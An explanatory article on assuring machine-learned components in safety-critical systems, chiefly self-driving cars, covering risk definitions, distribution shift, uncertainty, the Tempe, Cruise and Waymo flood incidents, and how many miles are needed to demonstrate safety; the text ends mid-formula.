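# Safety-Aware Learning and the Assurance of Learned Systems in Safety-Critical Use

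## Learned components in safety-critical systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, train brakes, ventilators, reactor shutdown systems and the emergency braking in an ordinary car. Engineers have become very good at building such systems. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) calculates that at this rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

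Machine learning is now entering these systems, mostly because it lets them work in places too varied for anyone to write rules for, such as a city street, where a car has to recognise whatever turns up. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A system can be autonomous without one. London's Docklands Light Railway is autonomous and has a good safety record, but McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that it runs in a controlled setting, where barriers keep people off the track and signals govern the trains.

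### Hazards, risks and the steps of safety engineering

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian without slowing is a hazard, and the injury that may follow is the harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown can be compared with a common car crash. No system is free of risk, so engineers consider a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. The tolerated level is different for an airliner than for the same aircraft in military service.

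Safety also depends on where a system operates. The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, includes restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Assurance for one setting does not automatically carry over to another. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that might be physically identical in a factory and in a retirement home, though the hazards would differ.

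The standard route to assurance is a functional safety assessment. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera films the road, a detector marks any pedestrians, and a controller brakes if a collision is coming. Engineers begin with hazard analysis, in which they list the conditions that could hurt someone (the car fails to brake for a person, or brakes hard for nothing with a lorry close behind) and trace what could cause each one. They assess each risk by likelihood and consequence, and devise a mitigation where the risk is too high, perhaps a radar to back up the camera. They then write the safety requirements, which are testable statements of what the whole system, its hardware and its software must do.

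Design and development come next, followed by verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that a system meeting that specification is fit for its purpose. After release, the makers monitor the system for faults and declining performance, and in regulated fields they document the whole process for certification. Engineers often draw the sequence as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right. The aim is to catch mistakes early, because a mistake found in late testing costs far more to fix than one found at the requirements stage.

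The whole procedure leans on the written specification. Each test on the right arm of the V answers to a requirement on the left.

### What changes when the detector is learned

Suppose the pedestrian detector is a neural network. Nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so the engineers collect many images, people draw a box around each pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts the network's millions of parameters until its outputs roughly match the boxes. The National Academies observe that the training examples take the place of the functional specification.

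That specification always has gaps, because nobody can photograph every pedestrian in every pose and light. To fill the gaps, engineers depend on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an image "between" two training images should get an answer between their labels. They can still specify the data with some care, by requiring images that vary in the weather and in the pedestrians' height, clothing and speed. They can also plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the amount of training data, and use it to estimate how many images a given accuracy will take. But they no longer have a line of code that someone can read and trace back to a requirement.

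The usual method of fitting the network is empirical risk minimisation. Given $m$ training examples, each with an image $x_i$ and a correct label $y_i$, the algorithm looks for the function $h$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number for how far the prediction $h(x_i)$ is from the label $y_i$. The formula is a plain average over the training set. (The word "risk" is a trap for anyone moving between the two fields. In machine learning it means expected loss, and it would match the safety engineer's meaning only if $L$ measured injury and damage.)

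An average can hide large differences between cases. A hypothetical example has two detectors and a training set of 10,000 pedestrians, 9,500 in daylight and 500 at night.

| Detector | Missed by day | Missed at night | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 (1%) | 100 (20%) | 1.95% |
| B | 190 (2%) | 25 (5%) | 2.15% |

If every miss costs the same, empirical risk minimisation prefers A, which misses four times as many people in the dark.

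Emergency braking systems also perform unevenly on real roads. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that tests cars, found that systems with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads, where most fatal pedestrian crashes happen (Claims Journal, *IIHS*, 2025). Spivey and colleagues (2024) then drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road, varying its clothing and the street lighting. Zino (2025) reports the results in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to see. A Subaru Forester hit it only once. The tests measured the whole braking system, so they can't show whether the detector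 or something downstream of it failed. They do show that the 27% overall reduction is a poor guide to how well a system will protect a pedestrian in reflective clothing at night.

A learned detector's errors are statistical, unlike a programming mistake, which an engineer can find and remove. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and a network with zero loss on its training images may still fail on new ones. Some theorems bound the loss on new data, but their assumptions do not hold in practice. The detector's misses are spread across a space of images that nobody can list, and retraining may remove some while adding others.

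### Distribution shift, rare cases and shortcuts

The average above also holds only if conditions on the road resemble the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use, and the National Academies trace it to three causes. First, the training data may cover part of the ODD poorly, as when a detector trained on clean, well-lit stop signs meets one in a snowstorm. Second, the data may come from a simulator, often because the real event is too rare or too dangerous to film, and the simulation differs from reality. Third, cases that were rare in training may become common in use, as happens when medical imaging systems move from a university hospital to one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

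Suppose a car using one of the invented detectors is driven only on late shifts, and half the pedestrians it meets are in the dark. Detector A would now miss 10.5% of pedestrians and detector B 3.5%, though neither detector has changed. Training gave A its slightly better average by allowing more errors on pedestrians in the dark, who were then a small share of the data.

Spurious correlations are harder to spot. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A pedestrian detector could similarly come to depend on zebra crossings if most people in its training images were standing on one. Ordinary testing may miss the problem because test images from the same source contain the same correlation. Engineers therefore alter backgrounds or other irrelevant details to see whether the prediction changes, or use explanation tools that show which parts of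 an image influenced the prediction.

A tightly drawn ODD can exclude conditions that the detector handles poorly, such as fog, but the car then needs a way to recognise those conditions. If that is also a learned component, it will have its own error rate. Novel objects raise a similar problem within the ODD. Developers can test a novelty detector only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether these represent the unfamiliar objects the car will meet.

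### Two kinds of uncertainty

A pedestrian detector can be unsure for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. If the training set contained few people on crutches, for example, the network's output for one is close to a guess. More images would help, and a learning curve that is still rising is a sign of this kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the observation. A figure 100 metres away in heavy rain may be a few grey pixels, and training on more photographs of that quality won't settle what it is. A better sensor might, but no sensor on the car can remove all aleatoric uncertainty, since a camera, for example, cannot see round a corner.

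A careful controller can hedge against either kind by slowing down and taking another sensor reading, provided the detector's confidence is calibrated, meaning that claims made with 99% confidence are true 99% of the time. But an ordinary classifier's confidence reflects how far an input lies from the boundary the network has learned between its classes. That distance is informative where training examples are dense, but where there are none, the data did not determine the boundary, and the detector can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

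In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) propose defining safety as the minimisation of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people passes some threshold, so a spam filter losing an important email does not qualify. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty applies when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

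Empirical risk minimisation deals with the risk half, and they count that as a real strength. They argue that it is not always a sufficient objective, for these reasons:

- The training examples may come from a different distribution than the one in use, and nobody may know what the difference is.
- Even examples from the right distribution leave large regions nearly empty, and there the output depends on assumptions built into the model and not on evidence.
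- The theory concerns long-run averages, whereas any one system faces a finite number of cases and can do much worse than its average.
- The loss measures a distance between prediction and label, while the human cost may depend on the situation in which the error occurs.

The point about finite numbers is somewhat weaker for a large fleet, because its cars together meet enough pedestrians for averages to be stable. The other points still apply at that scale. Some decision theorists would object to the definition itself, because they hold that probability can express all uncertainty. On that view, both parts of the definition combine into a single expected loss, but someone still has to supply a probability for conditions with no data.

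One alternative in the paper replaces the average with a worst case. Let $\theta$ be the unknown condition, $R(h,\theta)$ the risk of $h$ under it, and $R^*(\theta)$ the lowest risk achievable if $\theta$ were known. The engineer picks the $h$ that minimises $\max_\theta\,(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta))$. For the two invented detectors, $\theta$ is the share of pedestrians met at night, anywhere from none to all. Detector A could turn out 15 percentage points worse than B, but B at most 1 point worse than A, so the engineer picks B. This method requires someone to specify which values $\theta$ can take. Varshney and Alemzadeh also concede that cars and surgical robots have too many possible outcomes to list, let alone put a value on.

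### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and considered only physical harm, not chatbots or the wider debate on AI safety. The committee considered its most important finding to be that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, which the two fields must reconcile. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, the committee's chair, added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises everywhere.

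This is a panel's consensus, not a measurement, though the habits it describes are easy to recognise. Researchers tend to test a component in isolation on a benchmark, often with data collected for another purpose. The committee also found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. It contrasted 97% accuracy on a well-known image benchmark with an error rate of one in a billion, which it gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, since misclassifying an image does not necessarily cause a system failure, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

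How much safety engineering must change is less settled. The National Academies call for a new engineering discipline, whereas McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety methods still apply but need supplementing. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the National Academies committee keeps the V-model of development and changes the work done at its stages. Developers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a crossing at night, and engineer the training data so that error rates are lowest where an error would do the most harm.

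### What "safety-aware learning" covers

Safety-aware learning, in the sense used from here on, means training methods that take account of how much harm an error can cause, through the objective, the constraints or the choice of data. Researchers use the phrase and its relatives loosely. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) applied it to a learner that imitates an expert while a separate program, a verifier, checks each candidate policy against a safety specification and returns counterexamples. (A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does.)

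More recent work mostly ties the idea to one of three techniques. In *DriveSafer* (2026), "safety-aware training" means harm-weighted losses, which add penalties when a planned path leaves the drivable area or comes too close to other road users. Others mean a constrained policy, trained to maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost, a score for safety violations, under a limit. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) presents this as the usual model of safe reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning with safety requirements. Still others train a policy under a safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions before they take effect. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot this way and then ran it without the filter.

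Safety can also guide the choice of training data, though this gets less attention. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an estimate of approaching danger to decide when an expert should step in during training, so that the expert's guidance goes mostly to risky moments.

These techniques offer different kinds of protection. A harm-weighted loss shifts errors away from the cases where they do the most harm, but sets no upper limit on them. The limit on a constrained policy applies to an expected value, so a policy can satisfy it and still, on rare occasions, do something terrible. A filter checks individual actions, but it can protect a pedestrian only if the system has detected one.

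## Why the demand for safety-aware learning grew

When a learned detector fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still brake. A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so an error that a driver could once have corrected can directly affect braking and steering. The difference between average accuracy and dangerous errors therefore matters in practice, and it matters more as fleets grow and learned models take over more of the driving. A few well-documented failures have shown what can go wrong.

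### The size of the fleets

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, takes this figure from state regulatory data and adds that the cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter, nearly half of them without a passenger. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the service operated in 14 cities by September. The fleet had about 4,000 cars in October. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants five times as many within 14 months.

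Chinese operators are also large, though they publish different measures. Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides on its Apollo Go service in the last quarter of 2025, with a peak of over 300,000 in one week. By October 2026 Apollo Go had reached 30 cities, some outside China. It drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, less than the roughly 54 million Waymo drove in California alone. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide, a rival, had more than 1,800 vehicles by the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026).

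At this mileage, a fleet meets rare events regularly. If a situation arises once in a million miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a century. Waymo's cars in California would have met it 33 times in the third quarter, or roughly every three days. A training method that sacrifices performance in such situations to improve the average would therefore affect the fleet every week.

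The cars in a fleet also share their software, so a flaw in it usually affects all of them. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo cars in California in the quarter, about one every 200 miles. Waymo's remote staff can help a car that has stopped because it is unsure how to proceed, but they cannot replace a driver who can brake when a car has only one second to do so.

### From written rules to trained drivers

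A modular driving system works in stages. Perception finds and labels the objects around the car, prediction estimates where each one will go, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking. Engineers can train one stage and write the next by hand. In an end-to-end system, a trained model converts sensor readings into a driving path with no hand-written stage in between.

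The test cars that Uber ran in 2018 were modular. The best description of them is in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport accident board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Once perception had labelled an object, the software gave it a goal typical of its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Fixed limits capped the car's own braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. An engineer could read and object to any of these rules.

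Learned models have since come to handle prediction. Rules for predicting what road users will do are hard to write, because road users follow social conventions as well as the laws of physics. The National Academies describe learned prediction as now critical for self-driving cars.

Developers now also use training for the driving decisions themselves. In November 2026 Pony AI described an "AI driver" that learns basic skills in pre-training and then practises in simulated traffic by reinforcement learning. The company argues that only the second stage can take the system beyond the limits of human driving data and solve "long-tail" safety problems, meaning the many rare situations that ordinary data barely cover. Pony AI was pitching to investors, but it was also admitting that copying human drivers is not enough. In the same month Baidu launched Apollo World, an AI model that simulates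 the road environment. Baidu says the model is training the Apollo Go fleet, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

Neither example proves that a fleet is strictly end-to-end, since a developer can train the driving model and still surround it with hand-coded checks. But both companies now use training where Uber used rules, so an inspector can't look for a line of code that treats unknown objects as stationary. A learned planner could have the same blind spot because its training data contained few unfamiliar objects that moved, and nobody would find out until they tested for it. Developers who give up the rules therefore depend more on safety-aware training and on filters outside the model.

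Readable rules are no guarantee of safety either, and Uber's are the proof.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018 one of Uber's cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself through Tempe at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from then on:

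| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
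| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If any part of this was a learning failure, it was the classification, because developers normally train such classifiers, and a person walking beside a bicycle is hard to classify when people and bicycles belong to separate classes.

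By design, the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time its label changed, so a woman who had been moving steadily across the road kept becoming a new object with no history. Even the correct label might not have saved her, because Uber's system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that one would cross, it had to keep the pedestrian label long enough to observe a velocity. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block.

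The changing labels were a warning, but the car stayed at about 45 mph until 1.5 seconds before the impact, when it began to slow for a planned right turn.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, as designed. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. It expected the operator to take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had built it to do so only if that would prevent a crash, not if it would just make one less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

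A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at the full 7 m/s² from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, but that the limit on how fast braking could build up would have kept it around 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have achieved little that late, and more of the chance to slow the car was lost in the four seconds before.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking so that the radars would not interfere with each other. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo XC90, which either missed the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

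The operator, who was supposed to supervise the car, was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, and listed the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely looked at footage from the operator-facing cameras.

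One employee's carelessness does not fully explain this. The NTSB cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring which found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. A human backup may therefore become less useful as the system improves, leaving the software to handle more of the dangerous cases alone.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep each object's history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and remove the pause. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, so the fear that led to the pause seems to have been exaggerated, at least for the later software. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version had both better perception and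 better rules, and we cannot tell from the simulation how much each contributed.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, so the failure differed from the one in Tempe. According to Carrier Management's (2024) account of the findings, the car could not have predicted the first collision, and it slowed only marginally before hitting her.

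The car then dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at 7.7 mph, the failure that made the crash notorious. Its left wheel had run over her, most of her body was out of the lidar's view, and the software failed to locate her. The software also classified the frontal impact as a side impact and responded by pulling over instead of stopping where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, according to Exponent's review, the car had also misjudged its position and did not detect that it was already in the lane beside the curb, and that one camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, although the sensors were working properly.

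The error involving the legs looks like a familiar kind of learning failure, since few training sets can contain many pictures of a person under the car that is taking them. It is harder to tell whether learning caused the car to misread the impact, because a trained classifier or a hand-written rule could make that mistake. Pulling over was a design choice, which is reasonable after a minor collision in moving traffic but terrible when someone is under the car.

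Investigators compared the car with an alert human driver, who "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation," as quoted by IoT World Today. Such a driver would need to know only that the car had hit something. A rule to stay put after any unexplained impact would have required no better perception, though it would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic. Cruise filed a recall that November. In its description of the defect, quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said the collision-detection subsystem could make a car try to pull over when it should have remained stationary.

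California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company had disclosed about the crash, which a better training method would not have changed. According to Cruise, the department said the company had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Cruise staff played regulators a video of the dragging, or tried to, but had transmission problems. They did not describe the dragging aloud, according to the law firm's review quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

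### A flooded road, April 2026

On 20 April 2026 a Waymo car with nobody in it came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and carried on. Waymo decided on a recall four days later. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect.

Waymo left the box for the cause blank. An outsider cannot tell whether a learned planner gave too little weight to the danger of deep water or an engineer set a hand-written threshold too high. The car had detected the water, so detection was not the main problem. Depth is harder to judge because a car's sensors mostly show the surface of a flood. When the depth is unknown, the sensible response is to stop.

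The first remedy did not involve retraining. On the day of the incident Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Shared software has an advantage here, because the company could restrict every car within hours of a single event. It was still working on the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. (Waymo has had other recalls, including over school buses and construction zones.)

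### How much of this was learning

As far as anyone can establish, failures of learning explain rather little of what went wrong in these incidents. In Tempe, a classifier probably made the first error, but the discarded history, the missing goal for pedestrians, the Volvo's disabled emergency braking and the distracted operator each removed a chance to recover from it. In San Francisco, a design choice led the car to drag a pedestrian after a perception error. The cause of the flooded-road incident is not public. Safety-aware training could have helped with some of this, for example by making a missed pedestrian far more costly than a false alarm, but it would not have removed the one-second pause in Uber's system. The NTSB's investigation concentrated on safety culture and the management of risk in road testing. This evidence supports better engineering around learned components at least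 as strongly as it supports better training of them.

The incidents also cannot provide a failure rate for learned systems, because investigators report on crashes and not on the millions of uneventful trips. The incidents also involve three companies' systems over eight years.

These three cases suggest a pattern, but they were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot establish it. In each one, the car detected signs of danger that its software could not fully interpret, and it continued driving: an object whose classification kept changing, an impact of uncertain origin, and water of unknown depth. These are examples of the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty described in the previous section, and the systems lacked a safe enough default for handling it. Training a system only to give the most likely answer does nothing in particular to produce such a default, so developers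 have to build it in, either as a rule or as part of the training.

### Learning as a safety measure

Despite this history, learning is hard to keep out of cars, because nobody knows how to build a good enough pedestrian detector without it. Before deep learning, engineers designed by hand the visual features that a program should look for. The National Academies report that deep learning cut the error rate on a standard image benchmark from 26% to under 3%. Driving differs from a benchmark, but a hand-written detector would very likely have done worse than Uber's did. In the Cruise crash, the perception of ordinary traffic worked well until the impact.

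Human drivers are also a poor standard of safety. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and nearly all of these crashes involve human drivers. In San Francisco, a human driver struck the woman first and fled, and in Tempe, a human was in the car to prevent a crash. If learned driving systems crash less often than people, as Waymo maintains its own do, then delaying their use until they are perfect also leads to deaths.

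This is a good argument for using learning, but it doesn't say which errors are tolerable, and it holds only where the learned system is better. The National Academies give an example from drone racing. Researchers trained a drone by reinforcement learning until it beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but when somebody altered the track slightly, the human pilots won easily. A racing team can accept that loss and retrain the drone. On a public road, a change in conditions might be a flood or a woman wheeling a bicycle where there is no crossing, and a failure could kill someone.

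## How safe is safe enough, and how much driving shows it

Nobody has settled how safe a driverless car must be before it carries passengers. Engineers, regulators and companies use at least five targets, measured in different units, so a car can meet one and fail another.

| Target | Usual unit |
|---|---|
| One dangerous failure in a billion | Failures per hour of operation |
| Parity with the average human driver | Crashes of a stated severity per mile, on similar roads |
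| Parity with a competent and careful driver | Crashes avoided in a set of dangerous situations |
| A net reduction in harm | Deaths and injuries per year across the population |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unit; assessors judge each hazard |

In aviation, the one-in-a-billion figure usually refers to the chance, per flight hour, of a failure that could bring down the aircraft. Road statistics use miles, so comparing the two requires an assumed speed. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts the US death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours. A car that killed somebody once in a billion hours would be about 270 times safer than the average American driver.

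That average includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock's sources. If sober drivers drove nearly all the miles and accounted for only the other 59% of deaths, their rate would be about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. This overstates the difference, since some of the drunk drivers would have crashed even if sober. A target based on careful drivers is therefore stricter, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo avoids this problem by comparing its software, in individual conflicts, with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the hazard.

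Meeting a target of less harm overall also depends on how much the cars drive and what kind of travel they replace. For example, a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey puts an extra car on the road.

The International Organization for Standardization defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", as D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety*. US federal law has similar wording, and neither gives a number. D'Agostino and colleagues relate the idea to the duty of care in collision cases, where the test is whether a driver acted reasonably and prudently in the situation. Acting reasonably can even mean breaking a traffic rule to avoid a catastrophe.

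### Errors per image and failures per hour

The National Academies compare an image classifier's 97% accuracy with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, but give no unit for the latter. The classifier's 3% error rate is per photograph. If the 10⁻⁹ figure is per hour, as it usually is, converting between the two requires more information about the car.

Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour. A classifier that is wrong 3% of the time would make 1,080 errors an hour. If every error caused a crash, a limit of one crash per billion hours would allow only one error in 36 trillion images. But most errors are harmless, and a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in dozens of successive images. If misses were independent, a detector with a 3% miss rate would miss a pedestrian in five successive images only about once in 41 million such sequences.

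Misses in successive images are not independent, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one image usually hides them in the next. Uber's software in Tempe misjudged the same woman for more than four seconds. To convert a miss rate per image into a rate per hour of driving, engineers need to know how often a pedestrian comes within range, how long a miss lasts and how often another part of the car catches it.

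The National Academies conclude that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers have to design a system more reliable than its learned parts. They could add fault detection or backup sensors, or rely on the detector only when its reported uncertainty is low.

Backup sensors improve safety less when the same conditions can defeat all of them. If three sensors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand and fail independently, all three will miss the same pedestrian only once in a billion. But if heavy spray hides one pedestrian in a million from all three, the combined system will miss at least one in a million.

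### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death, and let $p$ be the unknown probability of a death in any one mile. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ is very close to $e^{-np}$. For 95% confidence, a statistician finds the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad np = \ln 20 \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

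Any higher death rate would make the clean record less likely still, so $3/n$ is the upper limit.

Setting $p$ to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When they wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, would need about two years to cover that distance at the rate it drove in California alone in the third quarter of 2026.

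The human benchmark has changed too. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, with 1.34 in 2022. At 1.34, a clean record of 224 million miles would be enough. Any target tied to human performance has the drawback that it becomes easier to meet when people drive worse.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is probably no deadlier than the average driver. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is probably no higher than the average driver's.

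### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers will eventually kill people, and luck affects the count. A count that averages 100 typically strays from that average by about 10, its square root. To show a real improvement, the difference between the fleet and human drivers has to stand out from this random variation. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

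$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H - \lambda}\right)^2$$

where $H$ is the human death rate per mile and $\lambda$ is the fleet's true rate. The constant 1.645 limits the chance of declaring an improvement that does not exist to 5%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show that it is safer. Over that distance, human driving would lead to about 124 deaths and the fleet's to about 99. The difference of 25 is roughly two and a half times the typical random variation in the fleet's count. Without the second constant, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really was 20% safer would then fail the test half the time.

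Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, halving the improvement more than quadruples the mileage:

| True improvement over human drivers | Miles needed, judged by deaths | Miles needed, judged by reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 3 billion |
| 10% | 51 billion | 720 million |
| 20% | 11 billion | 160 million |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 16 million |

The deaths figure in the bottom row is rough because the formula is unreliable for small counts. Kalra and Paddock consider even these distances optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, but that rate is an estimate and changes over time.

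Developers cannot drive their cars enough before release to prove that the risk of death is acceptably low. After release, a company with thousands of cars on the road can learn a lot, especially about injuries, and can detect a large safety improvement quickly.

### Targets that no amount of driving can reach

By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of driving without a failure. A single car driving day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 34 years.

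NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in the early 1990s. They also argued that testing several redundant versions to a modest standard and multiplying their failure probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that by testing would also take impractically long.

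Engineers do not rely on testing alone, however. They also have evidence from the design, from earlier versions and from how the developers worked. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed a way to combine such evidence with road mileage, known as conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. Here the assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below some good value $\varepsilon$, and the method fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. It assumes that a good system is only just good enough, with a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, and that a bad one is only just worse than the target $p$, where it is hardest to detect. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the target is at least

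$$\frac{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)e^{-np}}$$

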